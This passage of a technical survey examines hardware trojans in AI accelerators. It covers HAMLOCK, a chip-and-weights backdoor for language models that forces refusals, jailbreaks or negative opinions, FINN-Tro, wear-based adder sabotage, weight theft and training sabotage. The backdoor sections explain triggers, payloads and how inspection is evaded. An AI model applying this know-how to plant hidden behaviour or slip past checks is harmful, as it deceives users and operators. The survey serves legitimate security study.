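Also in 2018, Li and colleagues divided a trojan between the model and the chip. In their design, Hu-Fu, the network misclassifies a chosen input only when the chip switches on a particular subset of the weights. The signal often comes through a physical wire, so the attacker needs access to the device. The subset also made up a large part of the model, in one case five of the nine weights in each small filter.

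*Evil from Within* (Warnecke and colleagues, 2023) describes a trojan contained entirely in the chip. The trojan in *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) sits in the part of a Xilinx accelerator that loads the weights, where it intercepts selected weights as they load. This makes the network misclassify inputs, and the trojan adds only 0.24% to the circuit.

### HAMLOCK

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an image classifier without changing the chip. The attacker alters the model's weights so that every image with a certain mark, such as a small red square, gets a chosen label. Defenders have programs that search a model for this connection between mark and label.

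HAMLOCK moves the connection between the trigger mark and the attacker's label from the model to the chip. Amgain and colleagues altered one to three neurons so that their activations become unusually high when an image contains the mark, but the model alone still labels the image correctly. A small circuit on the chip monitors those neurons. When their activations are high, another circuit raises the score of the attacker's label until it is the highest.

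This division of labor keeps the added circuit small. Recognizing a mark in all kinds of images takes many multiplications, but the chip already performs them when it runs the model. The circuit only checks whether a few numbers are large, and in the simplest version it reads a single bit.

The researchers tested three classifiers (LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18) on four standard image datasets, using a 3-by-3-pixel mark. The attack succeeded on 100% of marked images in every test with one altered neuron, and on 93% to 100% with three. Without the trojan circuit, the altered models gave the attacker's label to at most 0.6% of marked images.

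The alteration lowered accuracy on ordinary images. The largest drop was from 71.6% to 68.8%, for VGG-16 on ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 categories. A customer who knew the original score could detect a drop of that size with a few thousand test images, but might attribute it to the rounding that manufacturers often apply to fit a model onto a small chip.

The reported overhead of "as low as 0.01%" is the lowest of several figures. The table lists the overhead of the three-neuron version in each accelerator.

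| Accelerator built for | Area of the accelerator | Added area | Power of the accelerator | Added power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 157,554 µm² | 0.06% | 51.6 mW | 0.05% |
| VGG-16 | 95,044 µm² | 0.10% | 0.70 mW | 3.39% |
| ResNet-18 | 2,840,087 µm² | 0.004% | 186.7 mW | 0.01% |

The trojan is the same size in all three accelerators, about 100 square micrometers, and draws about 0.024 milliwatts. The percentages therefore mostly reflect the size of the accelerator. The VGG-16 accelerator is the smallest because its designers reused the same circuits for many layers in turn.

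These figures come from a synthesis program and a 45-nanometer cell library, not from a manufactured chip. Amgain and colleagues call the trojan undetectable, but they did not try to detect its hardware part. They left logic tests and power measurements out of the evaluation, arguing that both would be impractical. If the foundry added the circuits, an owner might still find them by comparing images of the chip with the layout.

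The attacker in this scenario is the design house or foundry that a customer hires to put a model on a custom chip. This company has the complete model and a few sample inputs. In one test of the three-neuron version, five sample images gave a success rate of 70%, and 500 gave 98%.

HAMLOCK's trigger is external because the attacker supplies the marked image, and its payload, wrong labels, counts as degradation. The hardware can also combine triggers. In one test, the trojan stayed inactive when an image had only one of two marks and fired on 100% of images with both. Amgain and colleagues also describe versions triggered by marks in a certain order or by a set number of inferences, but report no results for them.

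### A trojan for language models

A trojan can make a classifier choose the wrong label by adding a fixed amount to one score, but no fixed addition would make a language model produce a coherent reply, because the model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes an attack that puts more of the payload in the weights. The altered weights contain the attacker's chosen behavior, which stays dormant on a chip without the trojan. When the trojan circuit detects the trigger, it briefly changes a few internal values, and the model then writes the malicious response without further changes by the hardware.

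The team tried three payloads. One makes the model refuse harmless requests, another makes it comply with harmful requests (a "jailbreak"), and the third makes it express a negative opinion of whatever topic the user raises. The table shows how often each succeeded when the trigger was in the prompt.

| Model | Parameters | Refusal | Jailbreak | Negative opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | Not tested | Not tested | 93.7% |
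| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.1 billion | 99.9% | 82.4% | 96.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.7 billion | 99.7% | 82.0% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek MoE | 16 billion | 93.0% | 69.2% | 89.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 91.5% | 78.2% | 96.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 99.5% as the best result for triggers in prompts, slightly below the best figure in its results. Jailbreaks worked least often, perhaps because the judge assessed the whole response, not just a fixed phrase. All five models are small or old by late-2026 standards.

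A trigger can also be text that the model itself writes. The user asks an innocent question, the model mentions a certain name in its answer, and the trojan fires on that name. A filter that checks only prompts would miss it. Amgain and colleagues report success rates of 99.7% for Qwen and 99.9% for Llama 2 7B when they tested this with the refusal payload. In a separate test with "OpenAI" as the trigger, the success rate was 76%, and the trojan never fired on closely related names. A comparable backdoor with no hardware component fired on 70% of those names.

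In tests of the detection step alone, the trigger fired on 98% to 100% of prompts that contained it, but also on 0.7% to 3.5% of ordinary prompts. At those rates, a tester who sent 100 ordinary prompts would have a 50% to 97% chance of setting it off at least once. A well-designed digital trigger, by contrast, may never fire by accident in a chip's lifetime.

With the trojan active, the false alarms raised Qwen's refusal rate on ordinary prompts from 1.7% to 5.1%. In the version with self-written triggers, the rate rose from 10.4% to 17.4%. An owner who ran the same altered model on the suspect device and on a trusted chip could notice such a difference without knowing the trigger. The difference was smaller for Llama 2 7B, at one to two percentage points.

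Programs that inspect only the model did much worse. One that looks for the effects of altered weights did no better than chance against this trojan, but caught nearly every use of a backdoor contained entirely in the weights. A test of the finished system's responses caught 93% to 97% of jailbreaks in one configuration and at most 12% in another. Dividing the trojan between the model and the chip therefore defeats inspection of the model alone, but tests of the two together may still detect it.

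The evidence for the hardware half comes from a model of about 260,000 parameters, some 26,000 times smaller than Llama 2 7B. Amgain and colleagues added the circuit to an open-source FPGA design for this model. They report that it added four lookup tables, the small blocks from which an FPGA builds its logic, to the original 232,998. It also added six one-bit memory cells and raised the estimated power draw by 0.07%.

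Four lookup tables seems too few for the circuit. Comparing two 32-bit numbers means reading 64 bits, and each table has only six inputs, so a single comparison should need about a dozen tables. In the same results, the share of tables in use rises from 25.78% to 25.82%, which would be roughly 360 tables on this chip, though Amgain and colleagues note that the design software gives slightly different results on each run. Even 360 tables would be only about 0.15% of the design, so the conclusion that the circuit is small probably holds.

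No experiment ran the full attack on a chip, which is a bigger gap. Simulations of the small FPGA design confirm that the circuit changes the right values at the right time. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations do not confirm the effect on the model's responses. The success rates for the larger models presumably come from runs in which software imitated the circuit.

### FINN-Tro

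An attacker can spoil a trained model's output without changing the model or seeing it or its data. FINN is an open-source compiler that turns a trained network into an accelerator design for an FPGA. Ahmed and colleagues altered FINN so that it adds a trojan to the network's last layer, which outputs the scores for the possible labels. Their attacker could be a rogue developer or someone who has tampered with part of the software.

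The trigger counts inferences. In periodic mode, the trojan fires on every *N*th input, and in persistent mode it fires on the *N*th input and stays active. The payload raises the score of one label, lowers it, or swaps the scores of two labels. All six combinations of mode and payload belong in the counter-based row, under degradation.

Ahmed and colleagues ran the infected designs on a PYNQ-Z1 FPGA board, with *N* set to 5. The most damaging version permanently raises the score of one label. It reduced accuracy from 92.96% to 10.12% on handwritten digits and from 84.19% to 10.00% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Both collections have ten labels, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores about 10%. Across all versions, the accuracy loss ranged from 0.90 to 82.84 percentage points, and the accelerators ran at nearly their normal speed.

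For the periodic mode, a simple formula gives the expected accuracy. If the classifier has accuracy A normally and B while the payload is active, then:

accuracy = (1 − 1/N) × A + (1/N) × B

With A = 84.19%, B = 10% and *N* = 5, the result is about 69%. With *N* = 1,000 it is 84.12%, a loss of less than 0.1 percentage points. An overall accuracy score would hardly reveal this loss, but a tester who compared the board's answers with the original model's, image by image, would find about nine differences in 10,000 images.

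The compiler's own check is much weaker. It runs a single input and resets the design each time, so it can't detect a counter that waits for a later input. Ahmed and colleagues correctly present this as a gap in verification, but it affects only one step of the process. With *N* = 5, testing more than a few images on the finished board would expose the most damaging version.

A longer counter would be harder to detect, and a counter of a given size waits much longer if it counts inferences instead of clock cycles. The board processed 1,995 photographs a second, so a 32-bit counter of inferences would take 25 days to run through its values, compared with 4.3 seconds for a counter of clock cycles at 1 GHz.

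FINN-Tro takes up more of its host than the other trojans. It increased the number of lookup tables by up to 6.71% in the digit classifier and 2.50% in the photograph classifier, and the number of one-bit memory cells by up to 7.49% and 3.98%. Power stayed within 9 milliwatts of the clean designs, which drew 1.6 and 2.1 watts. A customer with a clean copy of the compiler could rebuild the design with it and compare the results.

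### Adders that wear out early

Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, describe a trojan that adds no circuitry and has no trigger. It consists of swapping two input wires of an adder. Because A + B equals B + A, the result is unchanged, but the swap affects which transistors inside the adder spend the most time under electrical stress.

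These transistors age while their input is at 0. In the model Heidary and Joardar use, a transistor's threshold voltage rises with the product α × T, where T is its time in operation and α is the share of that time its input is 0. In a normal multiplier, α is similar for most of these transistors. After the rewiring, some have a much higher α than others, and those slow down first. Because a multiplier contains many adders in a row, a few slow adders can delay the whole result past the end of the clock cycle.

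Heidary and Joardar simulated multipliers in a 22-nanometer process, with a safety margin equal to four years of normal aging in the worst case. When they rewired every adder in an 8-bit multiplier, 16% of all possible input pairs gave a late, and so potentially wrong, result after four years. The figure was 35% for a 16-bit multiplier, and 3% when they rewired only the slowest path of the 8-bit multiplier.

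Accuracy stayed roughly constant at first, because the safety margin absorbed the extra delay, and then fell steadily. After four years, the average loss was 51% for image classifiers, 26% for a network that classifies chemical compounds and 14% for BERT, a small language model. The largest loss was 64%. BERT is a transformer, like today's large language models, but one small transformer is too little evidence to predict how much accuracy a modern one would lose.

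This trojan is always-on and has a degradation payload. The attacker is a foundry or a supplier of third-party IP, and doesn't need to know which models the chip will run. Of the four trojans, this one could be built into the widest range of chips, since Heidary and Joardar expect it to work in the multipliers of ordinary processors and GPUs.

The rewired circuit computes the same function as the original, so testing its logic can't reveal the change. An inspector could find the change by comparing the wiring with the owner's layout, but not if it was already in a multiplier the owner bought.

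However, the result depends on the simulated aging, and nobody has made a chip with these swaps. A chip that lowered its clock speed or raised its supply voltage to compensate for wear would make fewer errors. The attacker also can't choose when the errors begin, or stop them from appearing in a routine self-test.

### Where these trojans fit in the grid

| Trojan | Trigger | Payload | Must the attacker know the model? | Strongest hardware evidence |
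|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMLOCK | External | Degradation | Yes | Synthesis at 45 nanometers |
| Language-model trojan, trigger in the prompt | External | Denial of service, degradation or jailbreak | Yes | FPGA design for a tiny model |
| Language-model trojan, trigger written by the model | Rare-value | Denial of service | Yes | FPGA design for a tiny model |
| FINN-Tro | Counter-based | Degradation | No | Working FPGA board |
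| Rewired adders | Always-on | Degradation | No | Simulation at 22 nanometers |

All four rows of the grid have an example, but none of these trojans leaks data or attacks an accelerator's security processors. The researchers concentrated on the arithmetic, which distinguishes AI chips from other chips.

The new kind of trigger responds to a signal inside the model rather than a fixed pattern of bits arriving at the chip. A name can appear anywhere in a prompt, in many different sentences, so the bits that reach the circuit will differ each time. The model turns all these cases into a similar internal signal, which the circuit can recognize with a few comparisons. In principle, an attacker could use this to trigger a trojan by the meaning of an input, such as its topic or the type of scene it shows. Amgain and colleagues suggest a certain road sign in foggy weather.

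The experiments have so far shown only triggers that detect a mark or a word in many contexts. The image trigger was a small square of pixels, and the language trigger responded to a particular name but not to related ones. Such triggers are still more flexible than a comparator with a stored value.

When the trigger is a name in the model's own output, it is a rare-value trigger if the attacker waits for the name to appear, and an external trigger if he asks a question likely to produce it. "Rare" is relative here, since a common name could appear many times a day.

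The payload is harder to classify from the chip alone. Amgain and colleagues used the same hardware trojan for refusals, jailbreaks and negative opinions, changing only the weights. An engineer who found the circuit could not tell whether it was meant to deny service or spread a false opinion. The same was true of the Illinois Malicious Processors, whose payload depended on later software.

Jailbreaks don't fit well in the grid. They resemble privilege escalation because the user gets something the system should deny him, but the rule he gets around is in the model, not the processor. "Degradation" also describes HAMLOCK's payload poorly when the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives. If a face-recognition system accepts an intruder as an employee, the attacker has gained entry to a building. If trojans are labeled by what the attacker gains, that is closer to privilege escalation.

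None of the older schemes has an insertion phase or an abstraction level for weights. When a trojan is divided between a circuit and a model's weights, the two halves can also enter at different times. In one scenario, a malicious model provider publishes the altered model, and the accelerator supplier adds the circuit later. Only the circuit is strictly a hardware trojan, but an investigator who classified it without the weights would miss most of what it does.

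### Attacks on sound chips

In late October 2026, Lyngaas (2026) reported for CNN, in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, that attackers could hack the hardware underlying major AI models to make chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers. The published accounts of the research describe tampering with a model's weights on otherwise sound chips, not malicious logic inside a chip, so the research is not evidence about hardware trojans.

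何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, describes two demonstrations in which researchers from the security company Eclypsium changed model weights remotely. One model then gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute. Nvidia replied that strong protections on memory access block this method. This reply suggests that the attack changes stored data and not the circuits.

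Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents the demonstration as a joint project with Nvidia. Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026) states that compromising any one of an AI system's many hardware components could let an attacker change the weights. The attacker might do this through a trojan in one of those components, but might also use bad firmware or a stolen password.

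Attackers can also cause physical faults in a chip that has no trojan. University of Toronto's *U of T researchers find GPU vulnerability with catastrophic effects* describes GPUHammer, an attack on the memory of an Nvidia RTX A6000. It creates electrical interference that changes bits in parts of the memory the attacker did not access. A single changed bit in a weight can greatly reduce a model's accuracy if it belongs to the exponent, the part of the number that sets its scale. In the common 16-bit format, changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 65,536. An owner might see the same wrong answers as with a degradation trojan, but the attack does not alter the GPU's design.

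Weight2Shell, which the security company CertiK demonstrated in November 2026, is almost the reverse of HAMLOCK. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) explains that the backdoor uses differences in floating-point arithmetic to make an AI agent use its tools only on certain hardware. The whole backdoor is in the model, so bad behavior on one chip but not another doesn't by itself prove that either chip contains a trojan.

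### Limits of the evidence

Most of this work concerns edge devices, such as cameras and cars, which run a trained model on their own small chip. HAMLOCK explicitly excludes commercial GPUs and CPUs. The language-model trojan also targets custom edge accelerators, although two of the models tested are too large for most such devices. FINN-Tro infects designs for FPGAs. Heidary and Joardar extend their argument to GPUs but simulated only multipliers.

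The difference between a chip built for one model and a general-purpose accelerator matters most for divided trojans. In a chip built for one model, the attacker knows which circuit will compute which neuron. A general-purpose accelerator has thousands of identical units, and software assigns work to them. Amgain and colleagues propose that the attacker could infect a few units and use the software to assign the altered neurons to them. The attacker would then need control of the chip, the model and the compiler, which is plausible for a supplier that delivers all three but much less so for a lone foundry employee.

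The attacker also has to know the model in advance or be able to alter it later. A general-purpose chip may run many models that did not exist when it was designed. If the owner loads an unrelated model, the hardware half of HAMLOCK has no altered neurons to read. Lightly retraining the same model is a weaker defense, since HAMLOCK still succeeded at least 89% of the time afterward. FINN-Tro and the rewired adders don't require the attacker to know or alter the model, but they only make the chip give wrong answers and can't recognize a particular word or image.

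There is less physical evidence for trojans in AI accelerators than for those in ordinary processors. Unlike A2, none of the four recent trojans has been manufactured in a chip. FINN-Tro did run on a physical board, but only with small networks and a counter set to five.

All four experiments also measured only inference. None examined whether a trojan that caused occasional errors during training would leave lasting damage in the weights, or whether training would correct the errors.

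## Which classes matter most for AI accelerators

Large AI data centers use general-purpose accelerators, so an attacker needs a payload that is useful whatever model the chip runs. The payload also has to work among tens of thousands of other chips, where hardware fails every day.

### What an attacker would want

Much of the work on this subject starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which defines five security levels for AI developers. The report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. RAND chose this focus because weights take a huge investment to produce, are easy to use once stolen, and are easier to protect than training data or a model's architecture. RAND acknowledges that a model's integrity and availability also matter but leaves them out, so the report is not evidence that theft is a greater danger than sabotage.

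Later assessments are broader. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for RAND's highest security level that cover integrity and availability as well. Its contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, which could plausibly be enough to get a trojan into a chip. According to the draft, anyone who can modify a chip during manufacture can install backdoors that bypass all other security mechanisms.

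IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that draws on 21 experts, predicts that rival states will attempt theft and sabotage. It lists tampering with hardware before installation as a neglected threat. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) mention accelerator backdoors in a short paragraph on supply chains. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) see attackers moving from conventional goals such as privilege escalation to manipulating AI systems' outputs.

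None of these documents describes a trojan discovered in an AI accelerator, so they reflect expert opinion rather than experience. The attacks they discuss aim to steal model weights, corrupt a model or its answers, stop a cluster, or reach other customers' data.

### Leaking the weights

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits, or one terabyte. The time needed to leak the model is this size divided by the speed of the hidden channel.

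| Speed of the channel | One terabyte of weights | A 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 250,000 years | 4 minutes |
| 1,000 bits per second | 250 years | 0.3 seconds |
| 1 million bits per second | 93 days | Under a millisecond |
| 1 billion bits per second | 2.2 hours | Under a microsecond |
| 120 billion bits per second | 67 seconds | Under a microsecond |

A trojan that leaks through power draw or a faint radio signal is almost useless for stealing the weights of a large model. Even 1,000 bits per second seems optimistic in a data center, where the attacker would have to pick out one chip's signal among thousands. If 1,000 infected chips each leaked a different part of the model at that speed, the theft would still take 93 days, and the attacker would have to separate 1,000 overlapping signals.

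RAND notes that a model's architecture contains far less information than its weights and is much easier to steal. A later RAND report identifies 44 ways to attack algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to build and train a good model. At one bit per second, a trojan could leak a 10,000-bit description of an architecture in under three hours. It would first have to infer the architecture from the operations passing through the chip, which nobody seems to have demonstrated.

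A key is smaller still, and the chip holds it in a known place. A GPU has keys that encrypt its traffic and a key that proves its identity. An attacker with the identity key could impersonate a genuine GPU, and a customer might then send weights straight to him. To use either kind of key, he needs, besides the trojan, a copy of the encrypted data or a position on the network between the customer and the real chip.

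A trojan doesn't need a slow channel if it can read the accelerator's memory and write to its network or host connection. The last row of the table shows the speed of a typical connection between a TPU and its host computer. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them and no single chip would hold all of it, but a trojan in the chip's design would be in every one.

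Stolen data still has to leave the data center, so limiting outgoing traffic limits theft. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce such a limit around the machines that hold the weights. To make the theft of one terabyte take ten years, the limit would have to be about 25,000 bits per second, or some 3,000 characters of uncompressed text each second. That may be enough for a laboratory's internal research, but a public chatbot with millions of users needs far more.

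An attacker could therefore hide data in a public service's ordinary answers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models an attacker who collects weights this way through many accounts. The chance of success is (1 − p)ᵀ, where p can be read as the daily chance of detection and T as the number of days. If p is 0.1%, a theft that takes 1,000 days succeeds 37% of the time. Compressing the weights to a tenth of their size would shorten the theft to 100 days and raise the chance of success to 90%. As a defense, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the correct model would have produced each answer, which limits how much hidden data the answers can carry.

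A limit on network traffic doesn't cover data sent out by radio, which is one reason Thiergart and colleagues also call for shielded racks. The two defenses complement each other, because the limit keeps the model weights from leaving over the faster network and radio is too slow to carry them, but neither defense reliably keeps a 256-bit key from leaking.

### Natural errors in training runs

A trojan that spoils a training run would have to resemble silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error. Such faults also occur without a trojan. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) explains why the error correction in a GPU's memory does not help. A fault in the arithmetic circuits produces a wrong sum, which the memory then stores without change.

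The best-known failure rates come from the training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, which Meta described in 2024. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, 78% of them due to hardware. Meta attributed six to silent data corruption, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). The same paper reports that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

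Meta's figures imply one recognized silent error per 147,000 GPU-days, or one in about 400 years of running a single GPU. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce one about every day and a half. The true rate must be higher, because the figures exclude errors that went unnoticed.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from Meta. In a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, 37 of 678 interruptions came from silent errors or invalid numbers. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, and each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million.

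Few such errors are obvious. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent faults in the circuits of an Nvidia data-center GPU. Only 1.01% of the silent errors produced an infinite or invalid number, which can visibly halt training.

### Whether small errors harm training

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent errors. They trained identical models on these and on healthy machines. The errors changed the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, by at most 5.1%. The weights gradually drifted away from those on the healthy machines, but the loss, the standard measure of a model's error during training, stayed nearly identical. The faulty machines apparently produced different models of about the same quality.

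Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a particular task, also went well on most of the machines. But on one set of questions, the loss jumped during training on three machines. Two of the models recovered. On the third machine, the jump came too near the end for the model to recover, and it got every question wrong, compared with 91% right for the model from the healthy machine.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped chosen bits during matrix multiplications on one GPU. Only flips in a number's exponent had a measurable effect on the loss. Lasting harm came mostly from errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. In models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, repeating the latest training step whenever the numbers looked suspicious largely repaired the damage.

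These results are discouraging for a saboteur. Small random errors barely affect the model, while large ones show up in the loss, and the operator can then go back to a saved copy. The saboteur has to cause errors large enough to harm the model but too small to be noticed in the loss, and can't test them in advance because the model doesn't exist yet.

But random faults are only a rough guide to deliberate ones. A trojan could push the gradient in the same direction every time, so that its errors added up instead of canceling out. Nobody appears to have tested that in a large training run. Ma and colleagues also tested one machine at a time, whereas a trojan could be in every chip of a cluster.

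### Whether sabotage could pass for a fault

The frequency of errors would not reveal a trojan. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, one machine got almost 3% of the values in one part of the computation wrong, while others got fewer than one in a billion wrong. Errors that appeared only under heavy use would not be suspicious either, because, as *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes, training at full load can activate defects that the factory's stress tests missed.

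Operators also have little reason to investigate faults thoroughly. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes a system that removes whole groups of suspect machines, because finding the exact cause would leave thousands of GPUs idle. In one case, finding the faulty GPUs took more than eight hours of stress tests. A chip with a trojan might therefore be sent for repair without anyone discovering the trojan.

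The distribution of errors across machines is a better clue. Natural faults are concentrated in a few machines, like the seven at Meta, and engineers find them by running the same computation on many machines and looking for one whose result differs. If every chip contained a trojan triggered only by the data, all of them would give the same wrong answer and the comparison would miss it. Replacing a machine would not help, and the engineers would probably blame the software. To find the trojan, they would have to repeat the computation on a different type of chip and allow for small differences in rounding.

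Trojans that depend on wear, such as the rewired adders of Heidary and Joardar, would not have this advantage. Because of process variation, some chips would go wrong before others, and comparing chips would expose the faulty ones. These might pass for a bad production batch, which could be enough to hide the trojan, but the operator would stop using them.

### Corrupting a model's answers

Inference tolerates errors less well than training does, because no later step corrects them. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, reports that University of Toronto researchers reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping one bit in GPU memory. A user would notice that immediately, so a payload that changes only certain answers, as HAMLOCK and the language-model trojan do, would be more useful to an attacker. However, such payloads require altered weights and knowledge of where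 the chip will process those weights.

That knowledge is hard to get for a general-purpose accelerator. An attacker who could alter the weights of a leading model might need the trojan only to hide the change from people who inspect the weights. The checks proposed in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* could also expose altered answers if the comparison ran on uninfected chips.

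### Stopping a cluster

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. If F is the time between failures and R the time needed to recover, the share of time left for training is:

(F − R) / F

With the usual method, all the GPUs stop and restart together, which takes about 10 minutes and leaves 44% of the time for training. In Meta's newer system, only the affected group restarts while the others continue, which cuts the stall to about three minutes and raises the share of time spent training to about 80%.

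A trojan that stopped chips one at a time could hide among these failures only if it did little damage. Eight extra failures a day, a 10% increase, might go unnoticed, but even if each one destroyed a chip, it would take 34 years to destroy all 100,000. The operator would almost certainly notice 80 extra failures a day, because there would then be a failure every nine minutes. A cluster that needed 10 minutes to recover would make no progress, and the newer system would train for only about two-thirds of the time.

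A simultaneous shutdown of a cluster's chips would erase little of the training, because operators regularly save checkpoints, copies of the model from which they can resume. ByteDance's system can save one after every step while slowing training by less than 0.9%. The greater loss would be the chips, if the damage were permanent. Wan and colleagues point out that a large cluster never has enough spare machines to replace all those in use, and spares of the same design would contain the same trojan. The owner would have to buy a new cluster, perhaps while everyone else with the same chips was trying to do the same.

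Disabling a whole cluster at once with a trojan is difficult in practice. The payload has to do lasting damage, because if restarting the machines fixes them, the cluster might be running again within hours. Simple counters would not all trigger together, because operators install and restart machines at different times. An external trigger solves the timing problem but has to reach every chip. A trigger that waits for a rare data value could fire by accident somewhere in a large fleet and reveal the trojan.

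The attacker can also use a shutdown only once, since every owner of the chip would learn of it, so it is a weapon for a war or a severe crisis. Even then, there are other ways to stop a cluster. Guo and Tomlinson discuss denial of service through floods of resource-intensive requests, interrupted data streams, and attacks on power and cooling, but not through a shutdown built into the chip. Servers also contain small management processors that can switch them off remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that a compromise of this management layer can cascade across a cluster. An attacker who only wants to stop the cluster might do better to infect those processors than the accelerators.

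### Reaching other customers' data

Cloud companies rent the same accelerators to many customers, sometimes dividing a single chip among several. Guo and Tomlinson list leaks between customers among the main threats. They mention that if a GPU's memory isn't cleared properly, the next customer can read data left by the previous one. A privilege-escalation trojan could cause the same kind of leak on command by disabling the isolation between customers' memory.

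The attacker would not need to know what models the other customers run, because he could rent time on the chip, trigger the trojan with his own program and see what was there. As with the Illinois Malicious Processors, the harm would come from software written later, which could copy weights, alter them or crash the machine. It could also send data out through the attacker's own account at normal network speed, avoiding the slow channels that limit other leaks.

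The security processors that attest to the chip's integrity may be an even better target. If a trojan made one accept unauthorized firmware and still sign the GPU's attestation report, every protection that relies on the report would fail, and a remote customer would send data to a machine that an attacker controlled.

This target may become more valuable as security improves. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs still depend on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate memory and check code. They want future accelerators to do both themselves, so that a compromised host can't reach the weights. This is a sensible defence against hackers who take over the host, but it puts more trust in a single chip.

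Their draft also asks owners to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests check that the host can't read protected memory, that the signed reports are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned code. They would catch an always-on trojan that disabled one of these functions, but not a trojan with an external trigger, because the functions would all work until the trigger arrived.

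Most of this is inference. Researchers have demonstrated privilege escalation in fabricated chips, but only in small, simple processors, and nobody has published a trojan for a GPU's security processor. Privilege escalation is also less useful in a cluster used by only one laboratory, because there are no other customers to spy on and the attacker would first have to get a program or data to the chip.

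### Triggers and insertion phases for each aim

| Aim | Best trigger | Likely insertion phase | Must the attacker know the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal keys | External, or always-on with a receiver nearby | Design or foundry | No |
| Steal weights over the network | External | Design | Only roughly |
| Spoil a training run | Rare-value, or counter-based | Design or foundry | No for random errors, yes for chosen ones |
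| Change certain answers | External | Design, together with altered weights | Yes |
| Stop a cluster | External, or a counter that survives restarts | Design or foundry | No |
| Reach other customers' data | External | Design, including bought-in blocks | No |

External triggers matter most because an attacker who wants to steal something has to be in contact with the chip anyway. The exceptions are trojans that sabotage training or cause shutdowns. These could act without any further contact, so they would also work in the isolated clusters that Thiergart and colleagues propose.

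The insertion phase depends on how hard the target is to find. A foundry employee could probably recognize an accelerator's multiplier grids and encryption circuits in a layout. The logic that separates customers from one another or checks signatures is small and irregular, so the engineers who write it and the companies that supply blocks for it are best placed to alter it.

### Rival priorities

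AI laboratories and their advisers tend to put protecting model weights first, because thieves can run a stolen model without the laboratory's safeguards and the laboratory can't take it back. This priority makes sense for software attacks and insiders. But a hardware trojan would take centuries to leak the weights through a hidden signal, so the priority there is to protect the keys and memory barriers that guard them.

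Governments that depend on foreign chips worry more about remote shutdown, as China's questions about the H20 showed. A buyer has good reason to take this seriously even if it is unlikely, because a rival state may be able to pressure the chip's designer, and the shutdown would come when the buyer most needed the chips. But a designer that complied would risk its entire business. The fear is most reasonable for a country that has no second supplier.

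Researchers who build trojans for AI chips have mostly studied altered outputs, and Smith and Ingram expect attackers to turn to them too. The researchers' choice is weak evidence of what attackers will do, because researchers can easily produce and measure a wrong label on a small FPGA, while a GPU's security processor is secret and hard to experiment on. Altered outputs are a more serious concern in a camera or a car, where the attacker may know exactly which model the chip will run.

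### A ranking

The classes below are ranked from most to least important. The ranking is a judgment, and none of the sources proposes it. It assumes a state-backed attacker with access to the design or the foundry, general-purpose accelerators in a cloud data center shared by several customers, and an owner who runs normal tests but rarely takes chips apart.

1. **Privilege escalation with an external trigger, inserted in the design phase.** It works with any model, gives few signs in advance and leaves the choice of harm until later. Its main weakness is the lack of any demonstration on an accelerator.
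2. **Leakage of keys.** A few hundred bits are enough, and several fabricated chips have leaked keys. The attacker still needs the encrypted data, or a way to pose as the chip.
3. **Simultaneous denial of service.** The damage could be enormous and the attacker doesn't need to know the model, but it works only once and is hard to time.
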